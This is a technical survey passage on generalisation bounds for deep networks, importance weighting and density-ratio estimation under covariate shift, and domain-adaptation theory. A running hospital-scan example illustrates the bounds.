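For samples used in training, the bounds shrink at a rate of n to the power −1/(d_in + d_out), where n is the number of samples and d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. For a network with 784 input pixels and ten output classes, halving the bound would take 2⁷⁹⁴ times as many samples.

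### When the product of norms is too large

The product of norms can make the bound vacuous even without weighting. Golowich and colleagues point out that if every layer has Frobenius norm 2, the product is 2^L. For ten such layers, inputs of length 1, a margin of 1 and 10,000 samples, the product divided by √n is 1,024/100, or about 10, and the constants raise the complexity term to 97. Reducing that term to 0.1, or 10 percentage points, would take 9.4 billion samples from P. With weighted samples from Q, it would take 26 billion if older patients made up 10% of Q and 236 billion if they made up 1%.

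A Frobenius norm of 2 is small for a wide layer. He initialisation, a common scheme for choosing the starting parameters, gives a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix a Frobenius norm of about 45. For three ReLU layers with such matrices, the product of these norms is about 89,000, although the layers leave the length of a typical signal about the same. The spectral norms are only about 2.8 each, with a product of 23. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues uses this smaller product but multiplies it by C, which is about 2,600 when the reference matrices are zero, so the result is hardly smaller.

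Both papers prove lower bounds showing that some dependence on the product is unavoidable if one knows only the norms. The extra dependence on depth can be removed if the norms are suitably limited. Golowich and colleagues show that if the product of norms is limited and the network still computes something non-trivial, one of its early layers must be close to a matrix of rank 1, which passes on a single number. The network is then nearly a shallow network followed by a function of one variable. The resulting bound does not depend on depth, but it shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many samples.

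*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) replaces all Frobenius norms except the first layer's with spectral norms and still avoids any dependence on width. However, the number of samples its bound requires is exponential in (norm/error)². For a norm of 1 and an error of 0.1, that is on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ samples, ignoring logarithms in the exponent.

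Another approach measures how far training has moved the matrices from their initial values. In the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, the initial matrices can serve as the references Vⱼ because they do not depend on the data. C is then zero at the start and grows during training, so this approach helps if the network stays close to its initialisation.

### Can uniform convergence explain deep learning at all?

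Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the distance a network's weights move during training depends on the number of samples, n. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n. As a result, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Doubling the training set therefore reduced the test error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by at least 60%.

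Collecting more data makes these bounds larger, which is worse than being merely too large. Even the old bounds based on parameter counts shrink like 1/√n. However, this growth depends on the training settings. Nagarajan and Kolter updated the network after every image, and the bounds behaved better when they used larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter also argue that the method of proof is at fault. Shrinking the class of models can improve a uniform bound, and the smallest class that still works contains only the models that training produces on typical datasets. They construct a problem in which even this class gives a nearly vacuous bound, although every model in it has a tiny test error.

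Each input in their problem has a few coordinates that hold a clean signal, which determines the label, and D coordinates that hold Gaussian noise, with D much larger than n. One step of gradient descent gives a linear classifier whose coefficients on the noise are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. On a new input, the signal adds 4 to the margin and, if D is 1,000 times n, the noise adds about ±1, so the prediction is almost always right. On a training input, the noise adds about 32 to the margin because the classifier has memorised it.

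If we reverse the noise in every training input and keep the signals and labels, the margins become about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every reversed input wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is as likely as the original. A uniform bound may fail on a small share of datasets, but on the rest it must hold for every classifier at once. That share is too small to include every classifier's reversed dataset, so the bound must allow for a gap of nearly 1.

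A ReLU network shows the same behaviour without any coordinates reserved for noise. Nagarajan and Kolter drew two classes of points from spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on up to 65,536 of them. The test error fell like 1/√n, where n is the number of training points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which gives a dataset with the same distribution. The trained network misclassified every point in this new dataset. They conjecture that large networks learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training points. These distortions rarely affect new inputs, but they make the function class look complex.

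The argument also covers weighted bounds, since P = Q is the special case in which every weight is 1. However, on the reversed dataset the measured error is far above the true error, which is harmless for a user who worries about it being too low. The objection would not apply to a bound that only limited how far the measured error can fall below the true error. But Nagarajan and Kolter note that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes bounds, are in effect two-sided, and Rademacher complexity is the same in both directions because its random signs are symmetric. They also leave open whether uniform bounds can work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters.

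Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (*In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, 2019) accept that uniform convergence fails for the trained model itself in such examples, so they apply it to a surrogate, a second model that stays close to the trained one but belongs to a simpler class. The trained model's generalisation gap is then the sum of the difference between the two models' risks, the surrogate's own gap, and the difference between their training errors, and only the surrogate's gap needs a uniform bound.

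In linear regression with more coefficients than samples, for example, the trained model fits the noise in the labels exactly. Negrea and colleagues use as a surrogate the model that the same procedure would have fitted to noiseless labels. Under conditions on the inputs, the surrogate's uniform bound shrinks to zero, and they control the other two parts directly. Uniform convergence can therefore still help explain generalisation, but it is less useful as a guarantee, because someone with only the noisy data cannot compute the surrogate.

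### The bounds in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers are mostly pessimistic about norm-based bounds for deep networks. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) calls them vacuous at practical scale. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) adds that some cannot be computed because they contain unknown constants, and that some are negatively correlated with generalisation, so they favour the network that generalises worse. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) makes the same point about correlation, and objects that the bounds need the norms of the trained matrices, which theory cannot yet predict. These are brief judgements in surveys of related work, not new experiments, but they agree with Nagarajan and Kolter's measurements.

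*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) gives a complexity bound with no explicit dependence on depth for networks that stay close to their initialisation during training. According to the paper, earlier analyses of this case usually had a factor exponential in the depth.

The most encouraging numerical results are for networks with one hidden layer. In *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei and Xie (2026) multiply the distance each hidden unit's incoming weights have moved from initialisation by the size of its outgoing weight, then add up the products. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is never larger than the product of the two Frobenius norms, and is much smaller if the units that moved furthest have little effect on the output. The resulting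 bound depends only logarithmically on the width through this term, and a lower bound matches it up to a constant factor. Lei and Xie report bound values below 1 for networks with far more parameters than samples.

Their bound assumes that P and Q are the same. For ReLU networks, we can again replace xᵢ with w(xᵢ)·xᵢ, because the bound holds for any set of inputs and each of its terms scales with the inputs' magnitude. If the bound's complexity term grows by a factor of √d₂, a value of 0.4 would become 0.67 when older patients make up 10% of Q, and 2.0 when they make up 1%.

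## What happens to the guarantee when the density ratio has to be estimated?

The bounds for weighted samples assume that the density ratio w is known. Someone who designs the sampling knows w, but a hospital that adopts a network trained elsewhere has only scans and must estimate w from them. Under covariate shift, the estimate requires only unlabelled inputs from P and Q, which are usually much cheaper than labelled ones.

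### The extra error

Let ŵ be the estimated ratio. The average loss with these weights has mean E_Q[ŵ·g], while the risk under P is E_Q[w·g]. The bias is therefore

E_Q[ŵ·g] − E_P g = E_Q[(ŵ − w)·g].

For a loss between 0 and 1, the bias is at most E_Q|ŵ − w| in either direction. If ŵ averages 1 under Q, as w does, its errors above and below w balance, and this bound halves. The calculation treats ŵ as fixed, so ŵ should come from data other than the n samples it weights.

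Suppose the hospital knows that older patients (region B) make up 10% of Q, but has only 100 unlabelled scans from P. Older patients make up half of P, but by chance 55 of the 100 scans show them. Then ŵ is 5.5 on B instead of 5, and 0.5 on A instead of 0.56. E_Q|ŵ − w| is 0.10, so the bias is at most 5 percentage points. For the model that errs on half of B, the weighted average converges to 27.5% instead of 25% as the number of labelled samples grows, so collecting more of them does not remove the bias.

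The earlier margins still apply, with the maximum and second moment of ŵ in place of those of w, but the bias must be added. The bias term covers every model, including one selected by training. Since the losses of two models on the same input differ by at most 1, errors in the weights can make the selected model worse than the best in its class by at most E_Q|ŵ − w|, apart from sampling error. However, computing E_Q|ŵ − w| requires knowing w.

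### Methods for estimating the ratio

One method trains a classifier to tell inputs from P from inputs from Q. If it sees equal numbers of both, the correct probability that an input came from P is c(x) = P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)), and therefore

w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

If the numbers of inputs from P and Q differ, one multiplies the estimated ratio by the number from Q and divides by the number from P. Any classifier that outputs probabilities will do, but the probabilities must be very accurate near 1. Where w is 1, an error of one percentage point in c changes the ratio by about 4%. Where w is 50, the same error changes it to about 33 or 103, depending on the direction of the error. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital was almost never wrong, which suggests that weights estimated from it would be unreliable. The largest weights would depend on whether the network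 outputs 0.999 or 0.9999, a difference that changes w tenfold but barely affects the network's accuracy.

Kernel mean matching chooses a weight for each sample so that the weighted averages of certain features match their averages under P. As Kimura and Hino note, matching finitely many such averages need not give the true ratio, even with unlimited data. The method therefore uses a kernel K(x, x′), a measure of similarity that corresponds to a possibly infinite list of features Φ(x). With a Gaussian kernel, the averages of these features determine the whole distribution. For N unlabelled inputs x′ⱼ from P, the weights γᵢ minimise

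‖ (1/n)·Σ γᵢ·Φ(xᵢ) − (1/N)·Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖,

with each γᵢ between 0 and a cap, and their average close to 1. Solving this requires only the kernel values. However, the solution gives weights for the samples alone and not for new inputs, so one cannot check it on held-out data. Choosing the kernel width by the error of the final model would be circular, as Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) point out in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, because measuring that error under P already requires the weights.

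Sugiyama and colleagues instead fit ŵ as a function, a sum of Gaussian bumps with non-negative coefficients. Since ŵ·Q estimates P, they choose the coefficients by maximum likelihood, maximising the average of ln ŵ over the inputs from P under the constraint that ŵ averages 1 over the inputs from Q. They choose the width of the bumps by scoring candidates on held-out inputs from P. If w lies between two positive constants, the estimate approaches the best available combination of bumps at a rate of 1/√n when the set of bumps is fixed, and somewhat more slowly when the set grows with the data.

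Least-squares fitting minimises the mean squared error of ŵ under Q. Because E_Q[w·ŵ] = E_P ŵ, this error is

E_Q(ŵ − w)² = E_Q ŵ² − 2·E_P ŵ + d₂.

Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the first two terms, and d₂ does not depend on ŵ, so the error can be minimised without knowing w. For the same reason, held-out inputs are enough to tell which of two estimates has the smaller squared error. The square root of this error is an upper limit on E_Q|ŵ − w|, but held-out inputs cannot show how small the error is without d₂, so a guarantee needs some further assumption about w.

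If the inputs fall into a few known groups, all of these methods reduce to dividing a group's share of P by its share of Q. They differ in how they generalise between similar inputs when no input occurs twice.

### Why the largest weights are the least certain

Where Q has low probability, the weights are large and the data contain few inputs from Q for estimating them. Suppose P is known and the hospital has 1,000 unlabelled scans from Q. If older patients make up 10% of Q, about 100 of the scans show them, give or take 10, and the estimated weight is typically between 4.5 and 5.6. If they make up 1%, about 10 scans show them, give or take 3, and the estimate is typically between 38 and 71. This tenfold drop in their share of Q makes the weight ten times as large and its typical error about thirty times as large. The resulting error in the weighted share of older patients grows from 5 percentage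 points to 16.

Kimura and Hino describe estimating the ratio between distributions that are far apart in steps, through a chain of intermediate distributions. For a Gaussian shifted by six standard deviations, d₂ is exp(36), but for each of six shifts of one standard deviation it is only 2.7. The product of the six ratios is w, but the errors of the six estimates also multiply. Another remedy is to estimate the ratio of P to a mixture of P and Q, which gives the shrunken weights w/(1 − λ + λw) without first estimating an extreme w.

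An estimated weight can also be better than the exact one if it comes from the same samples that it weights. Suppose older patients are known to make up 50% of P and 1% of Q, but 110 of the 10,000 labelled samples come from older patients instead of the expected 100. The exact weight of 50 would give them 55% of the total. Dividing their share of P by their 1.1% share of the sample gives a weight of 45.5, which restores their share to 50%. This removes the noise caused by random variation in the number of older patients sampled, and reduces the standard deviation of the estimated risk from 3.5 points to 2.5.

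### From the weights to the trained model

*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) studies how an error in the weights affects the model a learner returns. In its setting, N unlabelled inputs come from P, and each input x receives a label with probability s(x). The labelled inputs then follow Q, and w(x) is proportional to 1/s(x). The share of labelled inputs within a group of identical or similar inputs is an estimate of s.

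Cortes and colleagues' main concept is distributional stability. A learning algorithm is β-stable if changing the sample weights by a total of t changes the resulting model's loss on any input, and therefore its risk, by at most β·t. They prove stability for kernel methods that minimise the weighted loss plus λ times the squared norm of the model. If the kernel K(x, x) is at most 1 and the loss changes by at most σ times the change in the prediction, β is at most σ²/(2λ). A larger λ therefore makes the model less sensitive to errors in the weights.

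They combine this with a bound on the error of the estimated s. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risks of the models trained with exact and with estimated weights differ by at most

(σ²/2λ) · b² · √( (ln(2k) + ln(1/δ)) / (p₀·N) ).

Here k is the number of groups, p₀ is the probability of the rarest group under P, and b is the largest value of 1/s(x), exact or estimated. The product p₀·N is roughly the number of unlabelled inputs in the rarest group, so a large N does not help much if one group remains rare.

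The bound is very loose. Suppose half of 20,000 scans from P show older patients, and a hospital labels 90% of the younger patients' scans and 10% of the older patients'. This gives 10,000 labelled scans, a tenth of them from older patients. With σ = λ = 1 and 95% confidence, the bound allows the risk to change by 1.05, which is vacuous. The weights typically change by only about 0.03 in total, so stability alone would limit the change in risk to about 1.5 percentage points. Most of the slack comes from applying the worst factor, b² = 100, to every sample.

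The corresponding bound for kernel mean matching grows with the largest weight instead of its square, but also with the square root of the kernel matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. This ratio becomes very large when some samples nearly coincide, so the bound may not shrink as n grows. Both proofs require a convex training problem, so neither covers neural networks.

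Cortes and colleagues also tested the methods on nine regression datasets from which they had sampled unevenly. Exact weights reduced the error on all nine, as did weights from groups formed by a decision tree. Kernel mean matching reduced the error on five and increased it on four. On California house prices, the normalised squared error was 0.395 without weights, 0.360 with exact weights, 0.375 with the tree and 0.595 with kernel mean matching. The tests were biased towards weighting, because Cortes and colleagues tried ten sampling schemes for each dataset and reported the one for which exact weights helped most. They also set the kernel width by one fixed rule, and a different width might have improved kernel mean matching.

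### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation adds an outcome model ĝ(x), which predicts the loss from the input. It averages these predictions over the unlabelled inputs from P, and uses the weighted samples only to correct them:

(1/N)·Σ ĝ(x′ⱼ) + (1/n)·Σ ŵ(xᵢ)·(gᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ)).

Let ḡ(x) be the true average loss at x. The first sum has mean E_Q[w·ĝ], the second has mean E_Q[ŵ·(ḡ − ĝ)], and the risk under P is E_Q[w·ḡ]. The bias is therefore

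E_Q[(ŵ − w)·(ḡ − ĝ)].

This is zero if either model is exact, which gives the method its name. Otherwise, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the product of the two models' root mean squared errors under Q.

In the hospital example, suppose ŵ is 4 on older patients instead of 5, and the outcome model predicts a 40% error rate on them instead of 50%. Weighting alone and the outcome model alone each give a risk of 20%. The combined estimate is 20% + 0.1 × 4 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 24%, one percentage point below the true risk.

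Large weights also add less noise here, because they multiply the prediction errors gᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ), which are usually smaller than the losses. For this reason, *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (Lam, Li and Prusty, 2020) combines kernel mean matching with kernel regression to estimate the average label under P. Its rates assume that w is bounded and depend on a smoothness parameter θ for the relation between inputs and labels. For θ = 1, the guaranteed error shrinks like n^(−1/6) for kernel mean matching and n^(−1/4) for the combination, if the unlabelled data grow with n. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 64 times as much data with kernel mean matching and 16 times as much with the combination. For very smooth relations, both rates approach the usual 1/√n.

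The same correction works for training. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, published in November 2025 what they describe as the first finite-sample bounds for it. The learner starts with an estimate ŵ and a pilot model f₀ that predicts the label, and then chooses the f that minimises

(1/n)·Σ ŵ(xᵢ)·[(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² − (f₀(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))²] + (1/N)·Σ (f₀(x′ⱼ) − f(x′ⱼ))².

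Lee and Ma assume that the average label at each input is the same under P and Q, that the class of models contains the function f* that gives this average, and that labels and outputs lie between −1 and 1. The estimates ŵ and f₀ must be bounded but can come from any method, ideally one fitted on separate data. With high probability, the mean squared difference between the trained model and f* under P is then at most

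4·‖ŵ − w‖·‖f₀ − f*‖ + terms of order 1/√n and 1/√N + Rademacher complexities,

where both norms are root mean squares under Q. If each estimate's error shrinks like n^(−1/4), their product shrinks like 1/√n. With 10,000 samples, two errors of 0.1 contribute a product of 0.01, whereas the corresponding term for weighting alone would be 0.1. The true w does not need a maximum, but d₂ must be finite, or the first norm is infinite.

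For ReLU networks with bounded Frobenius norms, the complexities also shrink like 1/√n, but they contain the same product of layer norms that made the earlier bounds so large. The other constants are large too. If ŵ is at most 5, f₀ is at most 1 and n = N = 10,000, one sampling term alone is 4.1 at 95% confidence, which is more than the squared difference's maximum possible value of 4. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 17 million inputs from each distribution.

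Lee and Ma also claim a faster rate, 1/n, for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, however inaccurate ŵ and f₀ are. This cannot be right in general, because if ŵ and f₀ are zero everywhere, the labels drop out of the objective and a linear learner returns f = 0 however much data it has. When both estimates are wrong, the bias in the fitted parameters is roughly the product of the two errors, and the squared error grows with the square of that bias. The 1/n rate therefore generally requires the product to shrink at least as fast as 1/√n.

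### Weighting in a latent space

A network that ignores irrelevant differences between P and Q will, for example, compute the same internal features for an X-ray film whichever laterality marker it has. Let R(x) be such a representation, a list of d numbers computed from an input x of p numbers. The density ratio between the two distributions of R(x) is the average of w over all inputs from Q with the same representation. Averaging cannot increase a mean square, so d₂ is never larger for the representation than for the inputs. This is why, in the earlier example of 784 shifted pixels, the d₂ of one pixel was enough if the mistakes depended only on that pixel.

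However, a representation can also discard a shift that matters. Suppose R(x) carries no information about age, and the other features have the same distribution in both age groups. R(x) then has the same distribution under P and Q, so every weight in the latent space (the space of representations) is 1. If a model that uses R(x) errs on half of the older patients and none of the younger ones, the weighted estimate of its risk is 5%, although its risk under P is 25%. The covariate shift assumption holds for the inputs but fails for the representation, because the same R(x) has different label probabilities under P and Q.

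Sufficiency rules this out. A representation R is sufficient if, once R(x) is known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, October 2026) builds a method on this condition. The method learns a representation from labelled samples from Q, trains a classifier to tell P from Q in the latent space, converts the classifier's output into weights, and fits a predictor with those weights, using separate data for each stage.

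Their main theorem assumes that the learned representation is exactly sufficient, that w lies between two positive constants, and that the label's log-odds and the log of the density ratio are smooth functions of the representation. If both functions have smoothness β and all the datasets grow together, the bound on the excess risk (the gap to the best possible predictor) shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors. Without the representation, p replaces d in this rate. For β = 2, d = 10 and p = 784, halving the bound takes 2⁷ = 128 times as much data with the representation and 2³⁹⁴ times as much without it. If only the predictor uses the representation and the weights are estimated from the original inputs, the rate still depends on p.

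This improvement depends heavily on the representation being sufficient. If it is not, a more general bound adds one term for the lost information and another for the average difference between the label probabilities under P and Q at the same R(x). Training the predictor on more labelled samples reduces neither term. When Jiao and colleagues include the error from learning a general representation, the bound again has a term whose rate depends on p. The high-dimensional problem is then learning the representation rather than estimating the weights.

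They do prove a full result for a simple case in which one of p independent coordinates determines the label probability and the learner must find it. The probability of picking the wrong coordinate falls exponentially with the number of labelled samples. For the best constant prediction, weighting in the original space multiplies the leading term of the excess risk by the d₂ of each irrelevant coordinate that shifts. Twenty such coordinates, each with a d₂ of 1.08, make that term about five times as large. Latent weighting avoids this factor, while using no weights leaves a bias that more samples do not remove if the relevant coordinate shifts.

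In experiments on six datasets, latent weighting had the highest average accuracy of four variants. Its lead over the best of the other three ranged from 0.6 percentage points on a simulated dataset to 8.4 on blood-donation data. Jiao and colleagues also compared it with established adaptation methods on Office-Caltech, a set of object photographs from four sources, and the results were mixed. When the networks started from random weights and trained on three sources, latent weighting beat all ten alternatives on the fourth, whichever source that was. When they trained on only one source, another method did better in five of six tests. With weights pre-trained on ImageNet and three training sources, latent weighting came last on three of the four targets. On the Amazon photographs it scored 85.9%, compared with 95.8% for ordinary training without adaptation.

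The experiments also depart from the theory. Jiao and colleagues tempered the weights, and they note that the photographs may not satisfy covariate shift. They did not measure whether the representations were sufficient or how accurate the estimated ratios were, so the cause of the poor results with pre-trained networks is unclear.

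## What can be guaranteed for inputs the sampling distribution never produces?

Importance weighting can't help with inputs that Q never produces, because there are no samples of them to weight. In the earlier hospital example, all the samples come from younger patients (region A), but half of the scans from P show older patients (region B). Let t₁ be a rule that labels every scan, and let t₂ be a rule that agrees with t₁ on A and gives the opposite label on B.

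The labelled samples from Q look the same whichever rule is true, and so do any unlabelled scans from P. A learning algorithm therefore returns the same model in both cases. If that model disagrees with t₁ on a share e of region B, it disagrees with t₂ on a share 1 − e. One of these shares is at least a half, so the model's risk under P is at least 25% for one of the two rules. Flipping a coin for every older patient does as well as that. Assuming covariate shift doesn't exclude either rule, because each labels a scan the same way at both hospitals.

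A guarantee on B therefore needs an assumption that excludes t₁ or t₂. One can assume that labels change only gradually from one input to the next, that a single model from a limited class fits both distributions, or that a simple program generates the labels.

### Smoothness

Suppose that the loss g changes by at most K times the distance between any two inputs. K is then a Lipschitz constant of g. The matching measure of mismatch is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one has to move the probability of Q to turn it into P. To derive the bound, pair each input x from Q with an input x′ from P. Then

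E_P g − E_Q g = E[g(x′) − g(x)] ≤ K · E‖x′ − x‖.

This holds for every way of pairing the inputs. The best pairing gives

E_P g − E_Q g ≤ K · Wass(P, Q).

The bound contains no density ratio, so it doesn't require P and Q to overlap. Suppose every older patient's scan is a younger patient's scan moved by 0.02. Then Q can be turned into P by moving half of the probability by 0.02, so the Wasserstein distance between them is at most 0.01, while the total variation distance is 0.5.

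The product of the layers' spectral norms is a Lipschitz constant for a ReLU network, because a matrix stretches the difference between two vectors by at most its spectral norm, biases cancel in the difference, and max(0, z) never moves two numbers further apart. Five layers of norm 2 give a constant of 2⁵ = 32, so at a distance of 0.01 the average output can change by at most 0.32.

That limits the change in the output, but the loss also depends on the true function, t. If the loss is |f(x) − t(x)|, its Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of the constants of f and t. With a constant of 10 for t, the bound on the change in the average loss rises from 0.32 to 0.42. Without a limit on t, there is no bound. For example, a network that outputs 0 everywhere has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but if t is 0 on A and 1 on B, the network's average error rises from 0 under Q to 0.5 under P. For t to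 change by 1 over a distance of 0.02, its constant must be at least 50, and a constant of 50 gives a bound of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, which is exactly the rise in error.

For classification, we also need to replace the zero-one loss, because it jumps at the decision boundary. The ramp loss from the margin bounds is continuous, with a maximum slope of 1/γ. If the probability of a positive label has Lipschitz constant K_t and the network has constant K_f, the average ramp loss at an input has constant at most K_t + K_f/γ. The assumption that label probabilities vary smoothly is strong in medicine, where a small nodule may be the only difference between a sick patient's scan and a healthy one's. Checking this assumption on region B requires labels from that region.

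The product of spectral norms can also be far too large. Suppose the first, third and fifth layers double one coordinate and halve another, and the second and fourth layers do the reverse. Each layer has norm 2, so the product is 32, but together the layers stretch differences by a factor of at most 2. Using 2 instead of 32 lowers the limit from 0.32 to 0.02.

High dimension causes a similar problem for the distance. In the earlier example, P moved each of 784 pixels by a tenth of a standard deviation, so the Wasserstein distance is 2.8 standard deviations. Average brightness has a Lipschitz constant of 1/28, so the bound limits its change to 0.1, which is exactly how much it changes. For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 32, the same distance gives a limit of about 90. Estimating the distance takes only unlabelled inputs, but in d dimensions (for d above 2) the error of the usual estimate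 from n inputs can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d).

### A restricted class of models

Another approach compares P and Q only through the eyes of the models one might use. If no two models in the class disagree much more often under P than under Q, then most of the difference between the distributions is irrelevant to the choice between them. Define

D(P, Q) = max over f, f′ in the class of |P(f ≠ f′) − Q(f ≠ f′)|.

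This is a total variation distance restricted to the regions where two models in the class disagree. It is the basis of a line of work that began with *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues and continued with *A theory of learning from different domains* by Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010). Their bound for classifiers, written in this notation, is

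R_P(f) ≤ R_Q(f) + D(P, Q) + λ,

where λ is the smallest value of R_P(f′) + R_Q(f′) that any single model f′ in the class achieves.

To prove the bound, let f* be the model that achieves λ. Wherever f is wrong, either f* is also wrong or the two disagree, so R_P(f) is at most R_P(f*) + P(f ≠ f*). The probability that they disagree differs between P and Q by at most D(P, Q). Under Q, f and f* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so Q(f ≠ f*) is at most R_Q(f) + R_Q(f*).

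The distance can be tiny even when P and Q share no inputs. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, Q is uniform on the even numbers, and P is uniform on the odd ones. Each model in the class answers "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it, so two models disagree on an interval. The counts of odd and even numbers in any interval differ by at most one, so D is 1/500, or 0.2 percentage points, whereas the total variation distance is 1. If some threshold classifies all the numbers correctly, λ is 0, and a threshold with a 1% error under Q has an error of at most 1.2% under P.

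In the hospital example, using a threshold on age doesn't help. The models "positive above 60" and "never positive" disagree on exactly the patients over 60, so D is 0.5 if those are the older patients.

D can be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone, using a classifier that tells P from Q. If the classifier sees equal numbers of inputs from both and has error rate e, the probability of the region it assigns to P is higher under P than under Q by 1 − 2e. D is the value of 1 − 2e at the lowest error over all regions of disagreement. For large networks, D can be close to 1, which weakens the bound. It is above 0.999 if the class contains both a network that always answers "no" and one as good at recognising hospitals as the network Zech and colleagues trained.

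### The discrepancy distance

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extend the comparison to other losses. Their discrepancy distance replaces the probability of disagreement by the average loss L between two models' outputs:

disc(P, Q) = max over f, f′ of |E_P L(f, f′) − E_Q L(f, f′)|.

This equals D under the zero-one loss. With the absolute difference as the loss, it applies to regression, where two models may differ on every input, but only slightly.

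They also arrange the terms differently. Let f_P and f_Q be the best models in the class for P and for Q. For a symmetric loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, as the zero-one loss and the absolute error do and the squared error does not, every model f in the class satisfies

R_P(f) ≤ R_P(f_P) + E_Q L(f, f_Q) + disc(P, Q) + E_Q L(f_Q, f_P).

Suppose that one model is best for both distributions, that it errs on 10% of inputs under each, that the discrepancy is 0, and that training finds this model. The new bound is then 10%, which is exact, while the bound with λ is 10% + 20% = 30%. Neither bound is always tighter. Mohri's lecture slides *Domain Adaptation* give a later version that allows any pair of models in place of f_P and f_Q. This version is never looser than the bound with λ, because the model that achieves λ can be used for both.

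The discrepancy can also be estimated from unlabelled samples, with an error that depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) names this dependence as a main difference from the earlier work, which used the cruder VC dimension. The margin of error is wide even for a very simple class. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, Mansour and colleagues' formula adds 8.9 percentage points before counting the complexity. The estimate is useless for a class of networks that can fit random labels. For any two finite samples, some network in the class can separate them, so the estimated discrepancy is 1 even if P and Q are identical.

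For kernel methods, the discrepancy limits the loss on every single input. Suppose that the kernel and the loss satisfy the conditions of the stability result of Cortes and colleagues, with the same σ and with c instead of λ as the weight on the squared norm. If the true function belongs to the class and labels the samples from Q correctly, then training on those samples instead of on labelled samples from P changes the loss on any input by at most

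σ · √(disc/c),

where disc is the discrepancy between the two samples. With σ = c = 1 and a discrepancy of 0.01, that is 0.1, on inputs Q never produces as well as on the others. The assumption that the true function belongs to the class does much of the work here. Like the stability result, this one doesn't cover neural networks, because the proof needs convexity.

This result suggests choosing sample weights that minimise the discrepancy, without estimating a density ratio. For thresholds on a line, each labelled point's weight is the share of unlabelled points that lie between it and the next labelled point to its right. But if two models disagree exactly on a region that contains unlabelled inputs from P and no samples from Q, no weighting can reduce the discrepancy below that region's share of the inputs from P. In the hospital example, if two models disagree only on older patients,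 this share is about a half.

### Why nobody can measure λ without labels from P

The distance depends only on the inputs, but λ depends on the labels under P. If the class contains only t₁, the distance is 0, and λ is 0 if t₁ is true and 0.5 if t₂ is true. The data are the same in both cases, so one can't determine λ from them. If the class contains both rules, λ is 0 either way, but the distance is 0.5 because t₁ and t₂ disagree exactly on B. Enlarging the class thus moves the uncertainty from λ, which one can't measure, to the distance, which one can, but it doesn't reduce the bound in the worse case.

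Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that no algorithm can avoid λ without labels from P. They consider three assumptions: the input distributions are similar, some model in the class has a low error on both, and covariate shift holds. If either of the first two fails, the remaining two assumptions are not enough.

The rules t₁ and t₂ show why similarity is necessary. When the class contains both, covariate shift holds and λ is 0, yet no algorithm can guarantee an error below 25%.

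Another example shows why the joint model is necessary. Suppose there are N possible scans, half positive and half negative in no visible pattern, and Q draws each one equally often. P draws only from the positive half or only from the negative half. The class contains two models, "always positive" and "always negative". They disagree on every input, so D is 0. Covariate shift holds, and the density ratio never exceeds 2. Yet λ is 0.5, because either model errs on half of the inputs from Q.

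A learner can only guess which half P draws from unless it finds an unlabelled scan that also occurs among the labelled ones. With 10,000 scans of each kind and N equal to a trillion, the chance of finding one is about one in 10,000. Weighting by the exact density ratio would solve this problem, so the difficulty lies in estimating the ratio. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that the total number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when a small class contains a perfect model for P. In some settings most of those samples can be unlabelled, which makes the result less discouraging in practice.

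Ben-David, Lu and colleagues also show that reweighting can greatly help or greatly harm on tasks that look identical to the learner. For example, let Q consist of 60% group X, which is all positive, and 40% group Y, which is all negative. P has 10% in X, 30% in Y and 60% in a group Z that Q never produces. A learner that must give every input the same answer chooses "positive" without weights and "negative" with weights that match P on X and Y. Weighting therefore reduces the error on P from 90% to 10% if Z is negative, but raises it from 30% to 70% if Z is positive.

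Many methods for neural networks learn a representation that makes P and Q hard to tell apart. Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, note that these methods are usually meant to minimise two of the bound's three terms, the error under Q and the distance. They do not minimise the third term, λ, and may increase it.

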